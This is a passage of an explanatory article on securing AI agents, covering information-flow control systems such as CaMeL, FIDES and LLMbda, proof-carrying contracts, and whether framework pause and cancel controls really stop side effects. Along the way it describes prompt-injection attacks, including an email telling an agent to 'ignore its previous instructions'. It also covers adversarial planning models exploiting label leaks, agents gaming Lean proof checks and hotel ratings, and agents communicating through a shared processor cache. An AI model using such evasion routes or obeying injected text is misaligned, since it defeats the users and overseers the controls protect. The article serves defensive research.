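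An adversarial agent would look for those rules. An assistant is unlikely to split a payment between a supplier's two accounts by accident, but one trying to exceed the cap only needs to discover the second account. To protect against such an agent, reviewers therefore have to consider what each rule permits, as well as whether it matches the original sentence.

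## Tracking where information comes from and where it may go

A gate that checks a transfer's amount and recipient can't detect whether the user or a stranger chose that recipient. Strangers can influence the choice because a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this attack, called prompt injection. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains text instructing the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction, the agent leaks that email using permissions the user gave it for something else.

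Developers train models to resist such text and add classifiers to detect it, but Garby, Gordon and Sands argue in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026) that each new detector leads attackers to find a new way around it. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's automated attack system GPT-Red consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. *Information-flow control* labels each piece of data by its source and restricts what data with a given label may influence, without inspecting the text.

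### Labels and noninterference

A label usually has a confidentiality part, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity part, which records whether the data is trusted. If the user and the accountant may read a bank statement, and the user and a supplier may read an email, then only the user may read a summary of both. If the email is untrusted, the summary is too.

The relation ⊑, which means "may flow to", orders labels. Public data may flow into a secret file and trusted data into an untrusted one, but not the other way round. A value that combines others gets the *join* of their labels, which is the least restrictive label to which all of them may flow.

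The goal of this tracking is *noninterference*, which means that an observer sees the same thing in two runs whose inputs differ only in information the observer may not see. For example, if only the user's bank balance differs, a stranger who receives the assistant's emails should see the same emails in both runs. The same definition works for integrity. If two runs differ only in the untrusted emails the assistant reads, it should make the same payments in both.

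A monitor can't check this from a single run, so labels enforce a stricter rule that treats a value as secret or untrusted if anything secret or untrusted might have influenced it. A language model's output must then carry the labels of everything in its context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts affected it. One email from a stranger would make every later tool call untrusted, and the assistant could do almost nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it an open challenge to decide which parts of a context to label separately.

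### CaMeL

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed avoiding this problem with two models. The *privileged* model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and the *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds labels to this pattern, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

Suppose the user asks the invoice assistant to email the accountant a summary of October's invoices. Rule 1 forbids sending personal data to anyone outside an approved list, and the accountant is on the list. The privileged model, which has seen only the request and the descriptions of the tools, writes a plan in a restricted form of Python:

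```
invoices = search_inbox("invoice", month="October")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", invoices)
send_email(to="accountant@example.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the plan:

1. It searches the inbox and stores the text in `invoices`, with a label that gives the mailbox as the source and the user and the approved list as permitted readers.
2. It passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply in `summary`, which inherits the label.
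3. Before sending the email, it runs a policy function that compares the recipient with the permitted readers of `summary`. The accountant is one of them, so the email goes out.

If one of the invoices contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statement to a fraudster, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can't call any tools, so the worst it can do is write a misleading summary.

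Separating the models isn't enough by itself. If the user had asked the assistant to use the address in the accountant's latest email, the plan would have to extract that address from untrusted text. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but could change the address. The policy function would catch this, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader.

CaMeL can enforce this version of rule 1 without a fallible judge because it treats everything from the mailbox as personal instead of checking whether a message contains personal data. As a result, it also blocks harmless summaries to anyone who isn't on the list. The operator still has to label the sources correctly and, as *SPA* (2026) points out, write a correct and complete policy for each tool.

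### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole plan before it sees any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that this causes most of CaMeL agents' task failures, because the need for an extra step sometimes becomes clear only after a tool returns its result.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. If a result has a stricter label than the model's current context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still read trusted results and pass hidden ones as arguments to later calls.

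When the model needs information from a variable, it can open the variable, but this makes its context untrusted and may rule out later actions. It can instead have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format. For example, the model could find out whether an email contains an invoice without adding the email to its own context. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so the operator may decide to accept it even though it comes from untrusted text.

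Costa and colleagues describe two main policies. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data determined it, and the second allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak but doesn't prevent the hijacking. An operator who uses only the first policy allows leaks caused by trusted requests, assuming that the user probably intended them.

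FIDES's confidentiality guarantee is weaker than noninterference. It enforces *explicit secrecy*, which covers data the agent copies or transforms but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the balance is above €5,000, the supplier learns something about the balance even if the email never mentions it. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

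With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the injection attacks counted in its AgentDojo evaluation. According to Garby and colleagues, the evaluation excluded two attacks as outside the scope of the policies. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents, because they wanted a noninterference theorem that didn't depend on one agent design. Every value in LLMbda carries a label. Each conversation with a model also has a label, which is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to it. A program can copy or clear a conversation, so programmers can write the two-model pattern themselves instead of having it built into the system.

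Their main theorem, checked in Lean, applies to every program in the language, including programs that run code written by a model. Because models respond randomly, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer sees. Suppose the observer sees "yes", "no" or nothing:

| User's balance | "Yes" | "No" | Run doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Low | 40% | 50% | 10% |

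The theorem requires the two rows to be *compatible*, meaning that a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 100%, must be at least as high as both rows for every visible result. Here 50% for "yes" and 50% for "no" meets this condition. If a low balance gave "no" 60% of the time and every such run finished, the total would have to be at least 110%, which would violate the theorem. Roughly, unfinished runs must be able to account for the whole difference between the rows.

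The property is called *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* because it doesn't protect information about whether a run finishes. LLMbda stops a run when a label check fails, so a refusal counts as an unfinished run and can reveal something about a secret. If every run finishes, the observer's probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, they can differ by at most the average share of unfinished runs, which is 15% in the table. The theorem compares only final results, so it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from timing either.

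The theorem applies to the interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that might behave differently. However, the code that contacts the model over the network is unverified, and Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are part of the program. Their banking tests used a simulated bank written in LLMbda. A real bank would need a trusted connection that labels incoming data correctly and checks labels before each payment.

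#### Treating untrusted data as trusted

The invoice assistant has to act on some untrusted data to do its job, because account numbers and amounts arrive in emails from suppliers. LLMbda therefore has an explicit step, `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted.

In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so that it can be the subject of a reply. With eight categories, an attacker who writes the email controls at most three bits of the subject. But `endorse` also works on longer values. If the program endorses an account number from an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses where the money goes.

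A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets. Whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses, and whatever the program endorses, secrets can't affect public results except through unfinished runs. Injecting an `endorse` step doesn't help an attacker either, because the results of code built from untrusted text stay untrusted even if that code endorses them.

The theorems don't show that any particular endorsement is wise, but reviewers can at least find each one in the program. FIDES's policy can instead allow short untrusted answers. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can then tell from a given run whether such an answer was an intended exception or a leak.

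### Two gaps in CaMeL

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for information to escape its labels.

One leak involves a branch that the plan doesn't take. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the plan assigns it a value. Suppose a plan sets a public note to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the user's balance is low. If the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so the note keeps its public label even though its value now depends on the balance. The plan can then send the note to anyone. LLMbda prevents the equivalent leak through a model's conversation by stopping any run in which a secret would determine whether a public conversation changes. An observer might still learn that the run stopped, which the theorem allows.

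The other gap arises from repeated refusals. When a plan fails, a loop outside CaMeL's interpreter gets a new one from the model and tries again. Whether a policy check refuses a plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit that no label records. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify a balance in whole euros below a million. CaMeL reduces the leak by censoring the error messages it passes back to the model, but this gives no formal guarantee.

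Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, avoids this kind of loop. Its model tests its code on invented data until the code works, then writes a final plan that runs on the real data.

Exploiting either of CaMeL's gaps requires a plan with a suitable structure. An outside attacker can't write the plan by injecting an email, so the gaps are probably more useful to an adversarial planning model.

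### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals across office work, Slack, banking and travel. It hides the attacker's instructions in the results of tools. Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking part with 16 tasks, nine attacks, three models and three repetitions, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Attacks succeeded in two of them. They also ran CaMeL with two of the same models, though some of its attacked runs didn't finish:

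| Agent and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

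Turning on the policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Randori did much better with its own checks on, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Randori's policies were less strict and it could endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, Randori completed 26 tasks instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus. The estimates are also imprecise because each figure comes from only 16 different tasks.

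Few attacks succeeded, largely because of the two-model pattern. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed tools that a plan for the task would never use. For example, an attacker cannot steal money if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the remaining 423 runs, the attacker could have used Randori's plan, so these runs are a better test of the labels.

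Other systems also complete fewer tasks when they enforce labels. Garby and colleagues cite results in which TypeGuard, the system from *Language-Based Agent Control*, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of these tasks require flows that no secure policy would allow, and suggested asking the user to confirm those flows.

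### Checking a plan against temporal rules

CaMeL checks each call separately. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which uses CaMeL's plans to check a whole task in advance. It turns the plan into a finite state machine with a state for each step. An `if` statement leads to two possible next states, and a loop can either repeat or end after each round. A model checker then searches every path through the machine for violations of the operator's rules. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of the offending path and prompts it for a new plan.

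The rules can include liveness properties, such as the requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation:

AG(*pay* ⇒ AF *confirm*)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". A gate can't enforce this rule, but CaMeLoT can reject a plan that never confirms its payments, because it has the complete plan before any money moves.

This guarantees only that the plan includes the confirmation. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so the confirmation may still fail, and CaMeL may block it while the plan runs. CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions in `if` statements, so it may reject a safe plan because of a path that could never occur.

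CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. On 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, CaMeLoT rejected seven plans that CaMeL allowed, and CaMeL blocked nine that CaMeLoT allowed. Most of these disagreements came from CaMeL's checks during the run, so operators need those checks as well.

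Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds rather than how often the additions would matter in practice.

### CaMeL with several agents

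A group of agents may be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill et al. asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the result in its message to a third agent that handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

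To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues give each agent one input for instructions, which the privileged model reads, and another for data, which stays hidden from that model and keeps its labels. The interpreter is meant to refuse any call whose instructions depend on a tool's output.

The resulting guarantee is *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted data can't add a step to the plans, but it can determine which planned branch an agent follows. Suppose the invoice assistant's plan pays an invoice immediately if it is urgent and asks the user otherwise. A fraudster could then get paid without the user's approval by marking an invoice as urgent. Noninterference would rule this out, because changing the untrusted invoice changes what the assistant does.

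Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and tested five models on 949 combinations of task and attack. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the new design. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.5 benefits from the new design. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against the new design.

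They ran all of these tests without policy checks, so the agents had no rules about who could receive data. The new design also inherits CaMeL's problem with branches not taken, which could let untrusted data affect the instructions without the interpreter detecting it. The implementation therefore may not always provide the guarantee. The design avoids the other gap because it doesn't retry failed plans.

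On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The new design reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

### Harmful requests from trusted sources

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. Randori endorsed the contents and paid, as the user had asked. Without `endorse`, the labels would have blocked the fraudulent payment, but they would also have blocked a genuine one. CaMeL's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

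The same problem arises when a user asks the invoice assistant to pay the month's invoices. Better evidence of where an invoice came from would help, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documents could justify less restrictive labels. A supplier's signature would rule out many forgeries, but it wouldn't show that the amount is correct.

The user can also directly ask for something harmful. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, a user told the security agent to skip the required approval and disconnect a computer from the network. CaMeL's source labels gave no reason to refuse, because the request came from the user. CaMeLoT rejected the plan because it broke a rule that applied regardless of who made the request.

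Labels protect against only some attacks by an adversarial planning model. CaMeLoT and LLMbda both treat constants in a plan as trusted by default, so a planner could write its own choice of account number into the plan and pass a check that requires a trusted recipient. The operator would then have to rely on a rule such as the daily cap, which applies regardless of where the account number came from. Rule 1 would still hold if the labels tracked every flow correctly, because the interpreter checks who may read the data no matter who wrote the plan.

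## Requiring a proof for each action

The daily cap protects the user no matter who wrote the plan, but someone first has to work out which calls would exceed it. This takes one line of arithmetic for the cap. It is much harder when a call's effects depend on hidden facts, other people or a service that may fail halfway. The operator could instead require the agent to prove that each call is safe and have a small program check the proof.

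### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour dates from the 1990s. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* considers applications that run some of their own code inside an operating system's kernel, where a mistake could compromise the whole machine. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the application's developers supply machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the same method for any host that receives programs from an untrusted source.

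If the policy forbids reading memory outside a table of ten entries, and the code reads entry *k*, the developers must prove that *k* is always between 0 and 9 at that point. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is quick, as with a sudoku, because the host only has to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules. The host doesn't need to know who wrote the proof or how, so a language model could have written it.

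### How Proof-Carrying Contracts works

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this method to agents' tool calls. Its framework, PC2, covers both users who want to restrict their own assistant and clients who hire another company's agent and can't inspect it. A system that the paper names the Airlock checks and runs the calls. It is unrelated to Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock, so "PC2 checker" is a less confusing name.

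The process has six steps:

1. The parties agree on a formal contract. It contains clauses that must hold at every instant, a goal and usually a deadline.
2. Each tool comes with a model, which lists every state the system might pass through during a call. This includes failures, partial results and changes that other people cause in the meantime.
3. The PC2 checker publishes a view, the part of the current state that the agent may see.
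4. The agent chooses a call and writes a proof for it, or has another program write one.
5. The PC2 checker derives the statement that the call requires from the contract, the tool models and the view, and checks the proof against it.
6. If the proof is correct, the PC2 checker runs the call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message.

For a tool with model *D*, an input *i* and a view *v*, the statement in step 5 has this form:

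For every state *s* of the running contract that matches *v* and obeys the clauses, *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one state *s*′, and every such *s*′ obeys the clauses.

The agent's proof has to cover every state that matches its view because the agent can't tell which one is real. If the contract hid the amount already spent, the agent could never prove that another payment fits the budget, since the budget might already be used up. The proof must also show that at least one *s*′ exists. Otherwise, if a model listed no outcomes for some call, "every outcome obeys the clauses" would be trivially true, and the agent could get approval for a call whose effects nobody had described.

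The PC2 checker has to derive the statement to be proved itself, because in Lean, the proof language PC2 uses, a submission can redefine notation so that the statement no longer means what it appears to mean. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system this way. Reservoir's page on *SafeVerify*, a tool that compares submitted proofs with a fixed specification, lists other tricks, such as adding axioms.

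Writing a proof takes time, and the world may change before the call runs. Between calls, the PC2 checker repeatedly runs a control step, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request states how many control steps may pass before the call starts, and the proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. The request expires if the call has not started within that number of steps.

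The control step matters most when doing nothing costs money. Suppose an agent rents cloud computers for €60 an hour, and shutting them down takes up to ten minutes. If the contract only required the bill to stay within the budget, the shutdown could start too late, because it could itself cost another €10. The contract therefore has to keep €10 in reserve, and the control step starts the shutdown while at least that much of the budget is left.

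### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate PC2 with a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- Spending commitments, including fees, total at most €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The PC2 checker holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency. An appointed *expert*, here a language model with a fixed prompt, rates hotels from photos and reviews. The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries that hotel first:

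| Call | What the proof must establish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for €260 | It has a recorded rating of at least 7 | Reject: no rating yet |
| Rate the Belvedere | The clauses hold whatever the rating is | Accept: the rating is 5 |
| Rate the Aurora | The clauses hold whatever the rating is | Accept: the rating is 8 |
| Book the Aurora for €900 | The total stays within €2,000, and the rating is at least 7 | Accept |
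| Send the passport to an address given in an email | The address is the consulate's | Reject |
| Collect the fee before the visa arrives | The bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa | Reject |

When the agent proposes booking the Aurora, it has spent nothing. Apart from unrelated changes such as new mail, the booking tool's model allows two outcomes: the records stay the same, or they gain a booking at the Aurora and a commitment of €900. In the first case, the clauses already hold. In the second, they hold because 900 ≤ 2,000, 8 ≥ 7, and nobody new has received the passport. Lean's automation can prove both cases without help.

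The second outcome would add the Belvedere, which doesn't have a sufficient rating. The required statement is therefore false, and a correct checker can't accept any proof of it. The PC2 checker doesn't have to detect the agency's conflict of interest or recognise that the email about the passport is a prompt injection. Asking for another rating doesn't help the agent, because the same hotel with the same evidence gets the recorded 5 again.

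Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with a fixed rule that caps each night at €600. The rule keeps the trip within the budget but forbids booking one night at €900 and two at €500, which together cost only €1,900. This comparison overstates PC2's advantage, since a gate with a running total, like the one for rule 2, would allow the same three bookings. The advantage should be greater for clauses that no program can decide in every case. Ray's theorem requires a gate that can decide whether any history is good, whereas the PC2 checker only has to check the argument it receives. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, for such clauses and with the same models and information, any safe gate that decides by itself must reject some call that PC2 would allow if the agent found a proof.

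### Commitment and completion

PC2's first guarantee, *commitment*, is that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, including during a call. The proof of this guarantee covers each kind of operation separately. The contract starts only in a state that obeys the clauses. The parties establish once, in advance, that control steps preserve them. A call runs only with an accepted proof that it preserves them, and a rejected request changes nothing.

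Like the proof of rule 2, this argument places no conditions on the agent, so it also holds for an adversarial one. It does require complete mediation, which PC2 obtains by assuming isolation, meaning that the agent affects the protected system only through approved calls.

The second guarantee, *completion*, covers how the contract ends. The PC2 checker pays the agency only if the goal holds when settlement begins, and the family can't veto a payment the agent has proved is owed. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the checker refunds the €300 instead.

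The deadline is enforceable because the contract states it as a safety property, which is that the contract is never still running after day 30. Settlement or termination must begin by then, although the bank may still fail to complete the transfer. Completion doesn't mean that the family gets its trip. Getting the trip would be a liveness property, and an agent can prevent it by never submitting a valid proof.

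### What the parties must trust

A bug in the proof checker could make it accept a false proof. PC2 relies on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof. Independent kernels have been written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and disagreements between them expose bugs (Lean, 2026). If several kernels must all accept a proof before a call runs, one correct kernel is enough to stop a false proof, provided the PC2 checker combines their answers properly. The surrounding code must also run the same call that the proof describes.

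Isolation is a more demanding assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a container or microVM with no network route except, if the contract allows it, to the company serving the model. The parties then have to decide whether that company may see what the agent sends it. The assumption also covers every other channel through which the agent could affect the protected system, including channels like the shared processor cache that OpenAI's agents used to communicate.

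The tool models and records must match the world as well. For payments, the PC2 checker reserves the maximum amount before it asks the payment provider to issue an instruction. For each instruction, the following must then hold:

amount charged ≤ limit issued by the provider ≤ amount reserved

Adding these up shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved, which the contract keeps within €2,000. Keeping reservations within €2,000 depends on the PC2 checker's code, which its developers can verify, but keeping charges within reservations depends on the provider. If the provider lets a hotel add a late fee above the limit, the family can pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was correct.

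Bookings raise a similar problem. A digital signature can show that a confirmation came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will hold the room. The agency could collect its fee for a room that the hotel later gives away, unless the hotel has committed to holding the reservation. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest listing all such assumptions before signing, along with who is responsible for each one and what happens if it fails.

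The contract treats the expert's verdicts as true. If a flattering description leads the model to rate a poor hotel 8, the agent can prove that the booking is allowed. A recorded rating applies only to the evidence it was based on, so an agency that could keep submitting new photos might eventually get the rating it wants. The contract should specify who selects the evidence and when a hotel may get a second assessment.

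Finally, the contract has to express what the parties want. The travel contract's formulas don't mention a destination, so an agent could satisfy them with three well-rated hotels in three different countries. Ciliberto and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, using AI systems to draft clauses and search for absurd results the clauses allow, so the parties can correct the wording before they sign.

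### Checked theory, untested practice

Ciliberto and colleagues formalised PC2 in Lean 4 and published the definitions, the checked proofs and an implementation. This makes mistakes in the mathematics much less likely. The proofs can't establish that a payment provider respects its limits, because that is an assumption of the theorems.

The paper reports no experiments with real agents. Its travel agent example uses schematic proofs, and the theory covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper. They propose an evaluation that would measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and whether the system completes useful work with acceptable overhead. Until someone runs that evaluation, the commitment guarantee is much better supported than the claim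 that agents could work productively under it.

Routine calls will probably cause few difficulties, since most proofs about payments and recipients need only simple arithmetic or a check against a short list. An agent dealing with hidden information and unreliable services may need much longer proofs. If it can't find them, the contract stays safe but the task doesn't get done.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

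PC2 is a narrow version of a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024). Under this proposal, an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which might be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Producing one takes three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system and its surroundings may behave
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable outcomes
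- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the travel contract, the tool models make up the world model and the clauses are the specification. The agent and the PC2 checker share the verifier's work. The agent finds each proof, and the checker confirms it. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees for AI systems in general, including those that act in the physical world.

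The proposal is most attractive for AI systems that people can't evaluate in other ways. An adversarial model might pass every test and misbehave later, and reviewers might not understand a plan from a system much more capable than they are. But a program could check a proof about the plan's consequences, and the check wouldn't depend on the model's goals or how it found the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should, where feasible, *overapproximate* the relevant effects, which means including everything that might happen even if some of it never does. The model therefore doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, a reliable limit on how fast people can move may be enough to prove that a delivery robot won't hit a pedestrian, even if the model can't predict where the pedestrian will walk. The model also doesn't have to be complete, because the detail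 it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates.

However, if the model overapproximates so much that the pedestrian could appear anywhere at any moment, the robot can never prove that moving is safe. A useful world model has to include everything that can happen, but exclude enough impossible events that the robot can prove some actions safe.

### Can anyone model an open environment?

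Andrew Dickson doubts that such models are possible for the environments that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He also argues that even with such rules, an AI system would struggle to get data on starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong claims about its effects. Engineers, he says, have understood these limits for decades.

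*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology. The speaker says that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown and that the necessary models would also require quantum chemistry. He or she compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker favours formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety, partly because an AI system restricted to producing such software couldn't compete with a generally capable one.

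In the LessWrong comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of verification replies, much as CSER did to the undecidability argument, that engineers can design systems with proofs in mind. Another commenter strongly supports proof-carrying code but still finds the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic". Designing for verification works well for a payment system, whose rules people wrote, but it doesn't help with a human body or a crowd of strangers, which nobody designed.

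Another reply is to learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build predictive models simple enough for formal analysis and update them as they act. It cites research in which the gap between such a model and its environment could be measured. However, the error measured in familiar situations may not predict the error in unfamiliar ones, which an adversarial agent would have reason to seek out. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions don't make a learned model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

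Young raises a different theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. He reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in every case. This may be a smaller obstacle when the agent supplies the proof, because every correct "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has evidence that a program can check quickly. But the result suggests that agents will sometimes fail to find that evidence.

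The objection about open environments seems right for broad specifications such as "the agent never harms anyone", because no available model covers every possible reaction to an email. It has much less force against a clause such as "the agent commits at most €2,000". Proving that clause requires a correct ledger and a payment provider that enforces its limits, but no model of how hotels or travellers behave. Yet the proof doesn't protect against harms outside the clause, so it can't resolve the worries about highly capable AI that motivated the wider proposal.

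### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas named in this debate is *Safeguarded AI*, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched with £59 million. David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal, was the programme's first director. Technical Area 1 was to build a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine-learning capabilities the approach required.

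In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the second phase of Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said recent frontier models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA shifted its efforts to expanding Technical Area 1.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and published a second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is now moving towards applications, and ARIA expects the first efforts to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. According to ARIA, the targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An open call may add a few more projects.

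These targets largely avoid the problem of modelling open environments, because engineers can describe a program or a chip far more precisely than a city or a human body. ARIA attributed its 2025 decision to faster progress in AI, so the decision doesn't show that ARIA has accepted Dickson's argument. The new projects could strengthen the software that systems such as PC2 rely on, including sandboxes, but they won't show whether anyone can write an adequate world model for an agent acting in an open environment.

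## Whether pause, cancel and timeout stop an agent's effects

An operator without a proof checker or a formal policy still has simpler controls. An *agent framework*, the software library that runs the agent's loop, usually offers an approval step, a cancel command and a time limit. When an action reaches an approval step, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", in the words of OpenAI's developer documentation.

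Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls prevent side effects in six open-source frameworks. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It sets out four conditions that operators would reasonably expect to hold:

1. While the agent waits for a decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a paused run resumes, no action takes effect twice.
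4. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when its side effect occurs, for example when a mail server accepts an email. All four conditions are safety properties, so a gate can in principle enforce them. None of the six frameworks met every condition that applied to it. Khan says this does not match what the frameworks' documentation implies, and leaves open whether each failure is a bug or a deliberate choice.

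### Acting during an approval pause

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's €400 invoice and email the plumber that the money is on its way. The developer has put an approval step before the payment. The model's response contains both tool calls, and the framework runs them in parallel, each on its own branch:

| Time | Payment branch | Email branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Requests approval and waits | Starts |
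| 0.3 s | Waits | Sends the email |
| 0.4 s | The user sees the request | Finished |
| 40 s | The user notices a wrong account number and rejects the payment | Finished |

A possible fraudster now has a written promise of payment, although no money has moved. The user couldn't have prevented this by reacting faster, because in every failing test the parallel action took effect before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver a decision.

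The failure is worse if the developer runs the approval step in parallel with the payment instead of before it, because the payment then goes through while the user is still reading the request.

Khan tested for this without a language model. He wrote small fixed workflows whose tools logged each effect and when it happened. The parallel action took effect during the pause in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run.

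Framework developers could reply that approval for one action was never meant to hold up others. Khan answers that an operator who requires approval before a refund expects the refund to wait. His results suggest that it often will. He generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain that runs all ready branches together in one step. All 577 effects in the same step as an approval request happened during the pause. The 363 effects that came after the approval step on its own path did not happen during the pause, nor did the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps.

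A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the problem by putting an approval step directly before each action that needs approval. But the developer has to know to do this, and Khan found no framework documentation explaining that parallel actions continue during a pause.

### Repeating an action on resume

Some frameworks resume a paused run by starting the interrupted step again from the beginning. Suppose one step pays a €400 deposit to a builder and then asks for approval to sign the contract:

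1. At 9:00, the step pays the deposit, requests approval and pauses.
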